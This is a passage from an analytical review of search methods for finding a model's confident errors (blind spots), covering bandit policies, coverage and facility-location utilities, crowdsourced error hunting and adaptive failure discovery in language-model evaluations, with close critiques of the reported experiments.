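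These values of δ are very low, however. The weights of all past pulls, across all regions, add up to at most 1/(1 − δ), which is 1.25, 2 and 5 for the three settings. With δ = 0.5, the bonus for a neglected region soon outweighs any possible difference in utility. By the published formula, a search with more than a handful of regions would then visit them almost in turn, regardless of the oracle's answers. A δ of 0.99 would raise this limit to 100, but the comparison did not include a value that high.

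This makes the Amazon result harder to interpret. If a policy that nearly ignores the answers can match UUB there, the answers may have given little guidance, possibly because those errors came from a change of subject and were spread more evenly than errors from missing groups. It is also surprising that discounted UCB beat ordinary UCB on the images. The authors attribute this to the changing yields, but the weights they used seem too short-lived to track such changes well. The experiment supports UUB over the listed alternatives on three of the four test beds, but it is weaker evidence that UUB's particular weights are the reason.

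The first version of the paper also states a theorem, omitted from the final version, that UUB's regret is within a factor of √B log B of the lower bound for changing rewards, where B is the budget. With a budget of 1,000 labels, that factor is about 218. Regret on the images cannot exceed 1,000, since each pull can add at most one error to it, so the theorem's guarantee would be useful there only if the lower bound were below about 4.6 errors.

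### Redrawing the regions

The labels UUB receives determine which region it samples next, but they don't change the regions' boundaries. If a region mixes white dogs with white cats, UUB can't search the two separately, even after many labels have shown which animals the model gets wrong. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest future work on revising the regions during the search.

Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, do this with a second model. The audited model, meaning the one under examination, stays fixed. A helper network learns from the oracle's answers, and the search looks where the two models disagree. It works as follows:

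1. The helper, a 50-layer network already trained on other photographs, converts each test image into a list of features. The k-means method then groups the images into as many clusters as there are classes, which is two for cats and dogs.
2. The images whose cluster does not match the audited model's label form the first candidate region.
3. The oracle labels images from this region, starting with those that are hardest to assign to a cluster.
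4. The helper trains on the new labels and predicts labels for the remaining images. Those on which it disagrees with the audited model form the next candidate region.
5. A score based on the helper's uncertainty, the labels of similar images and the training loss sets the order of the next queries. The last two steps repeat until the budget runs out.

In the cat-and-dog example, once the helper has learned from a few labelled white dogs, it may label other white dogs "dog" while the audited model still labels them "cat". The new region then contains the white dogs and leaves out the white cats. The description doesn't explain how to match clusters to classes. Clusters have no names, so someone has to decide which cluster stands for cats before comparing the clusters with the model's labels.

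The authors removed black cats from the training data of a small five-layer network, made "dog" the critical class, and searched 5,000 test images for errors. With a perfect oracle, their method found more errors than UUB or the search by Bansal and Weld. It also found more when the oracle gave wrong labels 5% to 30% of the time. At 30%, it found about 320 errors, while Bansal and Weld's search found fewer than 200. These counts may be too high, because an oracle with that error rate would also mark about 300 of every 1,000 correct predictions as errors, and the paper does not say whether its counts exclude these false alarms.

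In another test, Dong and colleagues asked several unreliable annotators about each image. This cut the number of images they could check to a third, and they found fewer errors. With fewer than 100 queries, their method did worse because the helper had too few correct labels to learn from. The method took 3.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 36.2 for UUB, although this difference hardly matters when people supply the labels.

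Part of the success probably comes from the helper, which was larger than the audited network and had already learned from a large photograph collection that includes many breeds of dog. Disagreements with a better classifier are a natural place to look for errors, but someone who has a better classifier might use it instead. The experiment does not show how the method works when the audited model is the best one available.

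*Guided Search for the Blind Spots of Predictive Models* also states that its method performs better at higher confidence thresholds, but the results for very confident predictions are less encouraging. The reported accuracy rose from 81% at a threshold of 0.65 to 85% at 0.75, then fell to 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95.

### Retraining the audited model

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) also retrain the audited model after each round. Their photographs show birds, zebras, trains, aeroplanes, giraffes or clocks, but the initial training set of about 1,000 images contains only birds, zebras and trains, so the model at first gets every aeroplane, giraffe and clock wrong. It labelled one aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999.

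The authors look for such errors by comparing the model's features for each image with people's descriptions of it. Five people describe each test image, and a program extracts the nouns and gives more weight to those that few other images share. For each prediction with a score of at least 0.65, the program lists the most similar images twice, once by the model's features and once by the nouns. The model's features may place an aeroplane near birds in the sky, while the descriptions place it near other aeroplanes. Rank-biased overlap measures how closely the two lists agree, from 0 for completely different rankings to 1 for identical ones.

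The program then moves the 100 images with the lowest overlap into the training set, takes their labels from the descriptions, refills the test set and retrains the model. One version, Pick3, adds only images from the three missing classes, so someone has to know in advance which classes are missing. Another version, Pick6, adds images from any class.

| Version | Round | Accuracy | Errors on missing classes | Errors on known classes |
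|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.46 | 529 | 29 |
| Pick3 | 5 | 0.83 | 130 | 35 |
| Pick3 | 9 | 0.85 | 95 | 59 |
| Pick6 | 10 | 0.82 | 134 | 40 |
| Pick6 | 19 | 0.84 | 98 | 53 |

The test set had between about 920 and 1,050 images in each round. Most of the improvement came early, and errors on the known classes rose as training continued. The model's average confidence in its errors on the missing classes started at 0.785 and fell significantly within the first three rounds, so many unknown unknowns became known unknowns.

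Han and colleagues also compared Pick6 with UUB and with Bansal and Weld's method. Pick6 found more unknown unknowns than either. However, Bansal and Weld's method improved the retrained model more when it selected up to 500 images, because its selections covered the missing classes more evenly. Pick6 did better with larger selections.

The comparison counts only the images that each method selected, which greatly understates the work behind Pick6. Each round needs five descriptions for each of about 1,000 test images, while UUB needs one label for each image it checks. The descriptions also serve as labels in this experiment. Once five people have mentioned an aeroplane, a program can detect that "bird" is wrong without comparing any rankings. The method therefore does not address the original problem of finding errors when labels are scarce, unless the descriptions already exist.

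Pick6's first selection was not very precise either. Of the first 100 images it chose, 55 belonged to the missing classes, which made up 51% of the test set. This is only slightly better than chance, unless the missing classes were rarer among the confident predictions.

Retraining suits a developer who wants to repair a model, but it is less useful for learning the limits of someone else's model, because each round examines a different model. An error found in the first round may be gone by the fifth, and retraining may have added new ones.

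### Newer policies for language models

More recent work applies similar policies to language models. The same request can succeed once and fail the next time by chance, so repeating a test can be informative. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) treats each test scenario as an arm, using 70 airline scenarios from τ-bench, which tests language models as customer-service agents. Each scenario has an impact score, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a failure involving an irreversible action.

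The policy uses Thompson sampling, an alternative to UCB. It keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate, which starts flat and narrows as results arrive. At each step, it draws a failure rate from each distribution, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. A scenario with few trials has a wide distribution, which sometimes produces a high draw, so the policy explores less-tested scenarios without a separate bonus. A second version also predicts failure rates from features known in advance, such as whether the task involves a payment.

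The authors recorded 824 trials and replayed them 30 times in different orders, removing each trial after use. The table gives the impact-weighted failures found, as a percentage of the most that any policy could have found:

| Policy | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario equally often | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
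| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The rules based on the highest failure rate also ran a random scenario 10% of the time. With 50 trials, multiplying the failure rate by impact did almost as well as Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling had a larger advantage at 300 trials, where the simpler rule was still exploring at a fixed rate. It did this well using only counts of failures and successes, even though the scenarios ran out of trials, as regions run out of inputs. This fits the earlier point that the order of random draws contains no useful information. After four failures and one success in any order, the average of its distribution for the failure rate is 5/7.

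Much of the advantage at 50 trials comes from the impact scores. The paper's cost figures imply that Thompson sampling with features found about 44 failures in 50 trials, twice the roughly 22 found by equal testing, but its impact-weighted total was 3.5 times as large. The total also rewards repeating the same failing scenario, and the paper acknowledges that more failures need not mean more varied ones. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead rewards an adaptive search for finding distinct kinds of failure and enough examples of each.

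A bandit can also choose topics instead of existing inputs. In *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), UCB picks a topic, and a language model writes new questions on it in the style of ones that the audited model will probably get wrong. A topic does not run out of questions, because the generator can always write more. *ProEval* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 questions per run and two methods of predicting which questions were hard. On questions that require implicit reasoning, Gemini failed on 26.0% of the questions guided by one method and 33.0% of those guided by the other, compared with 30.3% of questions written without guidance. For school mathematics, the figures were 31.3% and 20.7%, compared with 7.3%.

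Choosing topics contributed little to these failure rates. Without it, the same two methods produced failure rates of 40.3% and 33.0% for implicit reasoning, and 27.7% and 20.7% for mathematics. Its main purpose was to make the questions more varied, and it spread them slightly more evenly across topics in three of the four cases.

Huang and colleagues also search a fixed pool without dividing it into regions. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results of similar questions to estimate how likely each question is to cause a failure and how uncertain that estimate is. Among the questions likely to cause a failure, the search picks the one with the most uncertain estimate. Each answer updates the estimates for the whole pool. On implicit reasoning, 48% and 46% of the chosen questions caused failures, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen ones. Unlike UUB, the method can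 learn from other models' results on the same questions, which can give it an initial advantage.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, decide once which prompts to test further, rather than making a long series of decisions. They ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two small language models, then trained a classifier on the results to rank the prompts that had not failed, based on their wording and meaning. In a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had not failed on Qwen 2.5 7B produced at least one failure, as did 214 of 5,610 on Gemma 3n E4B. The top-ranked 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed on Qwen and 18.7% of those on Gemma, compared with an expected 10% for a random choice.

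A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well as the classifier. For Qwen, it found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier. For Gemma, it found 1.7 times as many, compared with 1.9 times for the classifier. Failures therefore clustered enough that known ones could be used to find others nearby, without any fixed regions. An automated judge labelled the failures and agreed with a human rater on 80% of a sample of 200 responses, so some of the hidden failures may be labelling mistakes.

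*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with data whose true labels are already known and instead uses its limited oracle queries to find out which examples belong to the same group of errors. This suits a developer who has a long list of mistakes and wants to know what they have in common, whereas UUB is for finding the mistakes.

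## What should the search be rewarded for?

In the 2017 experiments, a search earned one point for each error, minus the cost of labelling. Suppose a search has already found ten white dogs labelled "cat", and can use its remaining queries to find either 15 more or three errors of a kind nobody has seen before. Labelling costs aside, the 15 dogs are worth five times as much, although a developer would probably learn more from the three new errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that the reward for one type of error could fall once the search has found enough examples, for instance after someone has told the engineers about it.

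### Three objections to counting errors

Bansal and Weld argue that counting errors doesn't fully show a classifier's limits. Near-duplicates get full credit, so a sixth misclassified white chihuahua counts as much as the first error from an undiscovered blind spot. The count also doesn't measure how much of a blind spot the errors reveal. Five white chihuahuas score the same as five white dogs of different breeds, although the mixed group shows that the problem extends well beyond chihuahuas. Finally, an isolated error counts as much as one in a crowded part of the pool, where the classifier will often receive similar inputs.

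They illustrate the problem with their version of the cat-and-dog photographs, in which "dog" is the critical class. The first five errors found by an ideal bandit policy were mostly tabby cats near a cage, while the first five found by their own method were more varied. Five photographs are weak evidence, but the tendency follows from the reward, because once a bandit policy has identified the region with the highest error rate, it earns the most by continuing to sample there.

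How much this matters depends on what people do with the errors. An insurer that wants to reverse wrongly rejected claims should count every error, including near-duplicates, because each one affects a different customer. Bansal and Weld consider a user who wants to understand someone else's classifier, and they acknowledge that other purposes may need other utility functions.

### Rewarding coverage

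Their alternative treats each error as information about the inputs around it. If S is the set of errors found so far, the utility is

U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q),

where the sum runs over every input x in the pool, c(x) is the model's confidence score for x, and the maximum is over the errors q in S. Each input therefore counts only its most similar error. If the search has found no errors, the utility is 0. The similarity function is

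sim(x, q) = e^(−d(x, q)/σ),

where d is the distance between the features of the two inputs and σ sets how far coverage extends. An error covers itself completely, an input at distance σ by 37%, and an input at distance 2σ by 14%.

For example, suppose a pool contains five dogs that the model calls cats, each with a score of 0.9. The dogs lie on a line, and σ is 1. Three white dogs are at positions 0, 1 and 2, and two dogs photographed in dim light are at 10 and 11. Finding the white dog at 1 adds 0.9 × (0.37 + 1 + 0.37), or about 1.56. If the search then finds the white dog at 0, only that dog's own coverage rises noticeably, from 0.37 to 1, which adds 0.57. Finding the dog at 10 instead adds 0.9 × (1 + 0.37), or 1.23. The second blind spot is therefore worth about twice as much as another white dog, whereas a simple count would value them equally.

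This answers the objection about near-duplicates, and it favours errors spread across a blind spot. The treatment of crowded areas is less convincing, because the sum includes inputs that the model labels correctly. Finding an error among 100 correct predictions, each at a distance of half σ, adds about 55 to the utility. Finding one among ten other errors at the same distance adds only about 6. Yet the ten errors form a blind spot, while the error among 100 correct predictions is almost no evidence about its neighbours. The utility measures how many inputs lie near an error and assumes that the model behaves similarly on them.

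The search gets no reward for labels that confirm a correct prediction, although they would help to separate these two cases. Bansal and Weld recognise that such labels can mark the boundary of a blind spot, but leave this for future work.

### What the greedy guarantee requires

Even with every error known in advance, choosing the best B of them is too slow for large pools. But the coverage utility is submodular, which means that adding an item to a set never increases the utility by more than adding it to a smaller part of that set would. In symbols, if A is contained in A′ and s is in neither,

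U(A ∪ {s}) − U(A) ≥ U(A′ ∪ {s}) − U(A′).

The proof proceeds one input x at a time. A new error s produces a gain at x only if it is more similar to x than every earlier error, and the gain is the amount by which its similarity exceeds the highest earlier one. Enlarging the set of earlier errors never lowers that highest similarity, so it never increases the gain from s. Summing the gains over all inputs with positive weights preserves the inequality.

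This property gives a guarantee for a greedy search that knows where the errors are and always picks the one that adds the most utility. Let U* be the utility of the best B errors. If the search has reached utility U, adding all those errors would bring it to at least U*. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the gap U* − U, so one of them closes at least 1/B of it. Each greedy choice therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/B of the gap. After B choices, at most (1 − 1/B)^B remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. The search achieves at least 63% of the best possible utility. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, trace this result to 1978 and add that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share for all such utilities unless P = NP.

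In a real search, the locations of the errors are unknown, so any query may return a correct prediction and earn nothing. This uncertainty alone does not remove the guarantee, although Bansal and Weld say it does. Golovin and Krause consider installing sensors one at a time when any of them may be broken. If the failures are independent and their probabilities are known, choosing the location with the highest expected gain still achieves 63% of what the best adaptive plan would achieve on average. The same argument would cover a search for errors that occurred independently with known probabilities.

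The guarantee fails because errors cluster. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.1 and are equally likely to be both errors or both correct, checking either one first has an expected gain of 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, leaving out the confidence weights. If it proves to be an error, the other must be one too, and the expected gain from checking the other rises from 0.55 to 0.9, so returns no longer diminish. Guided search depends on this effect, so the conditions that would restore the guarantee would also prevent the search from learning from the errors it finds.

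*Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) studies searches for several types of rare item, where each further find of a type adds less reward. If the reward for m finds of one type is ln(m + 1), four finds of the same type are worth 1.61, while two finds of each of two types are worth 2.20. The paper proves that no fast policy can guarantee any fixed share of the best policy's expected utility in every case, even if it can look up exact probabilities at each step. In the hard cases, a few hidden items reveal the location of a large "treasure", and a fast policy has almost no chance of finding them. Earlier work had proved the same limit for a plain count of finds, so going back to one would not help.

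These are worst cases, and a policy can still do well in practice. Nguyen and Garnett's method compares possible next queries by assuming that the rest of the budget will go to a single batch chosen right afterwards. It found more balanced sets of items than competing methods in several tests, including one on drug discovery. Their reward is close to what Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed for future work, but it requires an oracle that identifies the type of each find. A person who answers "dog" hasn't identified whether the problem is white fur or dim light. A search could use DSP's regions as types, but a single blind spot might then count several times.

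Another option is to leave the unknown labels out of the objective. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) selects inputs whose neighbourhoods cover as much of the pool as possible, before any labels arrive. This restores the 63% guarantee, but only for how well the checked inputs cover the pool, so a search could score perfectly without finding an error.

### What the coverage experiment found

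Bansal and Weld's search multiplies the probability that an input is an error by the coverage it would add, and picks the input with the highest product. To estimate the probability, it groups the inputs into clusters and combines an initial guess with the results so far:

(λ × initial guess + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + checks made in the cluster).

With λ = 2, an initial guess of 0.2 and two errors in three checks, the estimate is 2.4/5, or 0.48. The better of the two versions bases the initial guess on the model's confidence score.

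They compared it with UUB, the 2017 bandit, and with a greedy search that knows where all the errors are:

| Test bed | Gain in coverage utility over UUB | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 24% | 63% |
| Sentiment | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon | 42% | 74% |
| Images | 46% | 48% |

The paper describes the all-knowing search as a "tractable upper bound", but that search is itself greedy, so the best possible utility could be up to 1.58 times higher. On the images, the coverage search therefore achieved at least about 31% of the optimum, and possibly much more.

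The gains over UUB are hard to interpret. UUB does not try to maximise coverage, and Bansal and Weld say they expected it to do worse on this measure. The version in their table is also a hybrid of UUB and the coverage search. It ran on k-means clusters instead of DSP regions, which may have hurt it, but within the chosen cluster it took the input with the highest expected coverage gain instead of a random one, which they found helped it.

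A later experiment by Bennette and colleagues suggests that variety was not the main reason for the gains. They ran the released code for both methods on photographs of cats and dogs, celebrity faces and footwear. Each of 1,000 runs drew 2,000 images that the model had confidently assigned to the critical class, and allowed 50 queries. The coverage search did better than UUB even on UUB's own measure, the number of errors found, largely because it chose predictions with lower scores, which are wrong more often.

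UUB also didn't appear to get stuck in one part of the pool. Bennette and colleagues measured the average distance from each image to the nearest one that the search had checked, and all the methods, including random selection, did about equally well. But this measure includes checked images that the model had classified correctly, so it reflects how well a search covered the pool rather than how varied the errors it found were. The distances were also based on pixels, which may be a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same kind of mistake.

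### Rewarding overconfidence

Both utilities so far also reward errors that are expected given the model's scores and so reveal no defect. Coverage weights each input by its score, but Maurer and Bennett point out that these weights apply to the inputs around an error, not the error itself. A search can therefore earn a high reward for an unremarkable error with a score of 0.66 if its neighbours have high scores.

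The weight is also too weak to direct a search towards confident errors. With a threshold of 0.65, the most confident input counts at most 1.54 times as much as the least confident. But in a calibrated model, a prediction at 0.65 is seven times as likely to be wrong as one at 0.95. If the two inputs have similar neighbours, checking the less confident one has seven times the expected gain.

Maurer and Bennette borrow their alternative from facility location, the problem of placing warehouses, for example, so that customers have one nearby. Their utility is

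W = Σ log(1/(1 − c(q))) − (average distance from an input in the pool to the nearest error found),

where the sum runs over the errors found. If a calibrated model is wrong at a rate of 1 − c, finding one error takes an average of 1/(1 − c) checks, and the reward is the logarithm of that number. Using natural logarithms, an error is worth 1.05 at a score of 0.65, 2.30 at 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.99.

The distance penalty encourages variety. In the example with five dogs, finding the white dog at 1 leaves an average distance of 4.2. Finding the white dog at 0 reduces this to 4.0, while finding the dog at 10 reduces it to 0.6. The three utilities therefore value the second discovery as follows:

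| Utility | Another white dog | A dog in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| One point per error | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.57 | 1.23 |
| Facility location | 2.50 | 5.90 |

The balance between the two parts of W depends on the units of distance. If every feature value were divided by 100, the two dogs would be worth 2.305 and 2.339, and variety would hardly matter. Maurer and Bennette mention that users could rescale the two parts to suit their priorities.

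A more basic problem is that the reward still favours ordinary errors near the threshold. For a calibrated model, the expected reward of checking a prediction with confidence c is (1 − c) × log(1/(1 − c)), which is 0.37 at 0.65, 0.23 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.99. Suppose predictions at 0.95 are wrong 10% of the time, twice as often as they should be. Checking one has an expected reward of 0.30, less than checking a perfectly calibrated prediction at 0.65. The distance penalty can change this order, but the reward itself does not always direct the search to where the model is most overconfident, which is where Maurer and Bennette intend it to go.

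The logarithm causes this. Without it, the expected reward for a calibrated model would be exactly 1 at every score, and the reward would be higher only where a model is overconfident. Maurer and Bennette included the logarithm to keep a search with a small budget from pursuing extremely rare errors. That concern is reasonable, but the logarithm partly brings back the behaviour they criticise.

Their search also estimates error probabilities without clusters. It starts from the classifier's scores. Once it has seen at least one error and one correct prediction, it fits a logistic regression to the oracle's answers to predict, from an input's features and score, whether the classifier is wrong about it.

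### The standardized discovery ratio

To compare searches with different utilities, Maurer and Bennette use the standardized discovery ratio. It divides the number of errors found by the number that the scores imply:

errors found / Σ (1 − c(q)), summed over all the inputs checked.

The ratio divides the number of errors a search finds by the number expected from the model's confidence scores. It is adapted from a medical statistic that compares deaths among a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. Suppose a search checks 50 predictions with a score of 0.7 and 50 with a score of 0.9. The expected number of errors is 15 + 5 = 20, so finding 30 gives a ratio of 1.5. If all 100 predictions had a score of 0.7, 30 errors would be expected, and finding 30 would give a ratio of 1.

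Bennette and colleagues show that if a large random sample has an expected ratio above 1, the model must be overconfident at some score. They caution that a high ratio from a guided search does not prove this, because the search does not choose its inputs at random. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs scored at 0.9, the model is wrong exactly as often as its score implies. But a search that checks only the 50 white dogs finds 50 errors where the scores imply 5, a ratio of 10.

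That ratio still reveals a defect, arguably the one that matters here. If every score were the true probability for its own input, each check would on average add as much to the errors found as to the errors implied, so no policy could expect to find more errors than the scores imply. A ratio reliably above 1 therefore means that the scores are wrong for some inputs, even if they are right on average. It does not show how many blind spots there are, since the search in the example found only one.

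Maurer and Bennette tested four searches on the data that Bansal and Weld released. From each dataset they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs, and they allowed 100 queries per sample. On the cat-and-dog photographs, the median ratio for the facility-location search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both UUB and most-uncertain search. Most-uncertain search checks the predictions with the lowest scores above the threshold. The facility-location search also typically did best on the Amazon reviews, but the four methods performed about equally on both sets of film sentences.

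Maurer and Bennette attribute this pattern to where the models were overconfident. For the film sentences, the overconfidence was mostly at scores just above 0.65, where most-uncertain search looks first, while for the reviews and photographs it was at higher scores. In the published version of their paper, most-uncertain search even beats the facility-location search on the facility-location utility for both sets of film sentences. In their view, the utility correctly rewarded a search that looked where the model was most overconfident. The result also fits the calculation above, in which the reward favours low scores even for a calibrated model.

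### The dispute over most-uncertain search

Maurer and Bennette call it "fundamentally unfair" to judge a search by a utility it was not designed for. Their most damaging result against the coverage search came from judging it by its own utility. Most-uncertain search achieved more coverage on all four datasets. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite on all four, with their coverage search first, most-uncertain search second and UUB last.

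The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Coverage search ahead | Most-uncertain search ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Data | test sets of up to 5,000 inputs | 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs |
| Text classifier | logistic regression on single words | the same |
| Image classifier | 5-layer network | 10-layer network |
| Features for measuring distance | words or pixels, condensed | words or pixels, condensed |
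| Error probability used to weight the coverage gain | that of the input to be checked | as printed, that of the input to be covered |

The size of the samples may help explain the disagreement. When a search checks 100 of 1,000 inputs, almost any large collection of errors will cover much of the pool, so the number of errors could matter more than their variety. Maurer and Bennette did find that most-uncertain search discovered more errors than the coverage search. The different image networks cannot explain the disagreement, since the ranking also reversed on the three text datasets, where the classifiers were the same type.

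The last row could also matter. Bansal and Weld multiply the coverage an input would add by the probability that the input is an error. Maurer and Bennette's printed formula for the same search instead uses the error probability of each covered input. A search that followed their formula could choose a photograph because its neighbours were probably errors, even if the photograph itself was probably classified correctly and would earn nothing. It would also favour low scores less, and favouring low scores is why most-uncertain search succeeds. This may only be a misprint, since their formula for their own search uses the right probability. But if their code followed the printed formula, the comparison was unfair to the coverage search.

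The experiment by Bennette and colleagues avoids this doubt because it used Bansal and Weld's own code. The coverage search and the most-uncertain search both scored well on coverage, and they found the most errors. This supports the view that finding many low-confidence errors is enough to do well on the coverage utility. But it is not an independent check, because Maurer and Bennette are two of the paper's three authors. Only the cat-and-dog photographs overlap with the earlier datasets.

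The coverage search's advantage over most-uncertain search looks fragile. It appeared in one experiment, whose results table gives no measure of variation, and disappeared when others repeated the comparison many times. Maurer and Bennette's explanation also holds for the datasets where the model was most overconfident at high scores. If predictions at 0.9 are wrong 20% of the time, they are wrong twice as often as they should be, but still less often than calibrated predictions at 0.65, which are wrong 35% of the time.

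Results also conflict for the original reward of one point per error. In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues reported that UUB beat most-uncertain search, but Bennette and colleagues found that most-uncertain search discovered more errors. The models may explain the conflict. Lakkaraju and colleagues' main results used decision trees, which rank inputs only coarsely because every input in a leaf gets the same score, while Bennette and colleagues used neural networks with corrected scores. Another difference is that Bennette and colleagues ran UUB on clusters from Bansal and Weld's code.

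Most-uncertain search needs no regions, features or feedback from the oracle, so any guided method should at least beat it on the guided method's own utility. But a high score on either of the first two utilities does not make most-uncertain search a good way to find blind spots, because it checks predictions in order of increasing confidence, starting at the threshold. If the pool contains more predictions between 0.65 and 0.8 than the budget covers, it will never reach a white dog at 0.99.

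## Does guided search find more than random testing?

Random testing is equally likely to check every input in the pool, so it never skips a white dog because of its score. But it is slow when errors are rare. Attenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can keep their ads away from it. Suppose that 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and that the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages with hate speech and 95% of those without. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but its figures fit an accuracy of 95%.) Of 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. Someone who checks all 20,000 pages therefore finds about 1,000 false alarms on harmless pages but only one page of missed hate speech, which is the kind of error that worries advertisers.

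Checking only pages labelled harmless, the critical class here, eliminates the false alarms but hardly speeds up the search, because about 18,980 of the 20,000 pages have that label and only one of them is a missed page.

### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues built a game called Beat the Machine to have people look for the missed pages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, submitted the addresses of pages they expected the classifier to misclassify. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Separate, trusted judges decided what each page contained.

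The first version failed because players had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours for the judges, so they couldn't tell whether their approach was working. The second version showed the classifier's label immediately and awarded provisional points, which became permanent once the judges agreed. Players then looked for the easy errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier labeled as hate speech. Some cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming each time that the classifier was wrong.

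The designers therefore split the game into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless and one for the reverse. They also made the payment proportional to the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents for an error made with nearly 100% confidence. A page that the classifier got right with low confidence earned a small bonus. As with the utilities for automated searches, the reward largely determined which errors players submitted.

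The final version ran against two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The baseline was a random sample stratified by confidence, which was the usual way to check such systems. Stratified sampling divides the range of confidence scores into bins of equal width and draws the same number of pages from each. Uncertain predictions are rare, so this method checks far more of them than a plain random sample would, and it finds more errors.

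| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors in players' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | just over 25% |

A quarter of the errors that players found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the stratified sample had scores close to the classifier's decision threshold.

The players also found different kinds of pages from those in the stratified sample. A model trained on either set did poorly on the other, which suggests using both methods.

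### Was the comparison fair?

The percentages in the table are based on different sets of pages. Players saw the classifier's verdict before they submitted a page, so they could try many pages and discard the ones it got right. The 27% leaves out these discarded pages, while the 9% includes every page the reviewers inspected. The paper doesn't report how many pages the players tried or how long they took, so the effort needed to find an error is unknown.

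With this help, players could limit themselves to apparent mistakes, yet only 27% of their submissions turned out to be errors. Some players may have misjudged the pages, and others may have wanted only the basic payment or the small bonus.

Players could also go straight to websites known for hate speech. In the example above, the classifier misses 5% of hate-speech pages but only one page in 20,000 overall. Someone who inspects only hate speech will find missed pages 1,000 times as often as a random tester, even without knowing the classifier's weaknesses. A better test of the game would compare the players with people who collect hate speech without seeing the classifier's output.

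The fully confident errors are stronger evidence for the game. If the share was the same for both classifiers, about seven in every 100 hate-speech submissions were fully confident errors. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that finding one error among a good classifier's most confident predictions may take millions of random checks. The players' selective submissions could explain a threefold difference in error rates more easily than a difference this large.

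### The whole procedure against simple rules

In Beat the Machine, people did the exploring. Lakkaraju and colleagues gave that job to an algorithm and asked people only for labels. After comparing bandit policies on the same regions, they compared their whole procedure, DSP followed by UUB, with four simple ways of spending the same budget:

- checking inputs at random
- using most-uncertain search
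- checking the inputs with the largest average distance from the training examples
- checking the inputs that are farthest from their nearest training example.

The guided search had the lowest regret on all four test beds. It beat the two distance rules even though only the distance rules use the training data. One possible reason is that a white dog may closely resemble a white cat in the training data.

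The size of the advantage is harder to determine, because the paper reports its results only as regret curves, without a table of the errors found. For the photographs, the gap between two curves shows how many more errors the better search found, but not how many each search found in total. A gap of 100 could mean 110 errors instead of 10, or 1,100 instead of 1,000.

In a footnote, Bansal and Weld call cumulative regret an inappropriate measure because all methods have the same regret once they have checked the whole pool. The budget in these experiments was a fifth of the pool, so the curves had not converged. But random testing with that budget finds a fifth of all the errors on average, so no method could have found more than five times as many. Guided search could beat random testing by a larger factor if the budget were a tiny fraction of the pool, as it would be for a filter that handles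 billions of pages.

The experiments also provide little evidence about rare errors, because the authors planted large biases in most of the data. For example, all the dogs in the training photographs were black, so a large share of the test photographs that the model labelled "cat" were probably dogs, and even random testing would find plenty of errors.

### When does guidance pay?

An example shows what the advantage of guided search depends on. A pool of 10,000 confident predictions contains a blind spot of 100 inputs, or 1% of the pool. The model is wrong on 80% of the inputs in the blind spot and 5% of the others, and testers can label 200 inputs.

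The pool contains 80 + 495 = 575 errors, an overall rate of 5.75%, so 200 random tests find 11.5 errors on average. Only 1.6 of those come from the blind spot. The chance of finding no blind-spot errors is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%, and the chance of finding at least two is a little under half. Even with two, someone would have to notice what they have in common among about ten unrelated errors.

Guided search could find at most 85 errors. A searcher who already knew where the blind spot was would find 80 errors in 100 checks there and 5 in the other 100 checks.

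Now suppose the searcher has divided the pool into 100 regions of 100 inputs, and one region happens to match the blind spot exactly. A simple search checks one input in each region, then a second in every region where the first was an error. The probability of two errors is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% in the blind spot and 0.25% in any other region. The search uses the remaining labels, about 94, in a region that produced two errors, and moves on if the errors stop. It finds about 56 errors on average.

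The result is very different with ten regions of 1,000 inputs. The region that contains the blind spot also contains 900 ordinary inputs, so its error rate is only 12.5%. If the search labels ten inputs in each region and uses its other 100 labels in the region with the most errors, it picks the one with the blind spot only about a third of the time.

| Method | Errors found with 200 labels |
|---|---|
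| Random testing | 11.5 |
| Guided search, ten broad regions | 13 |
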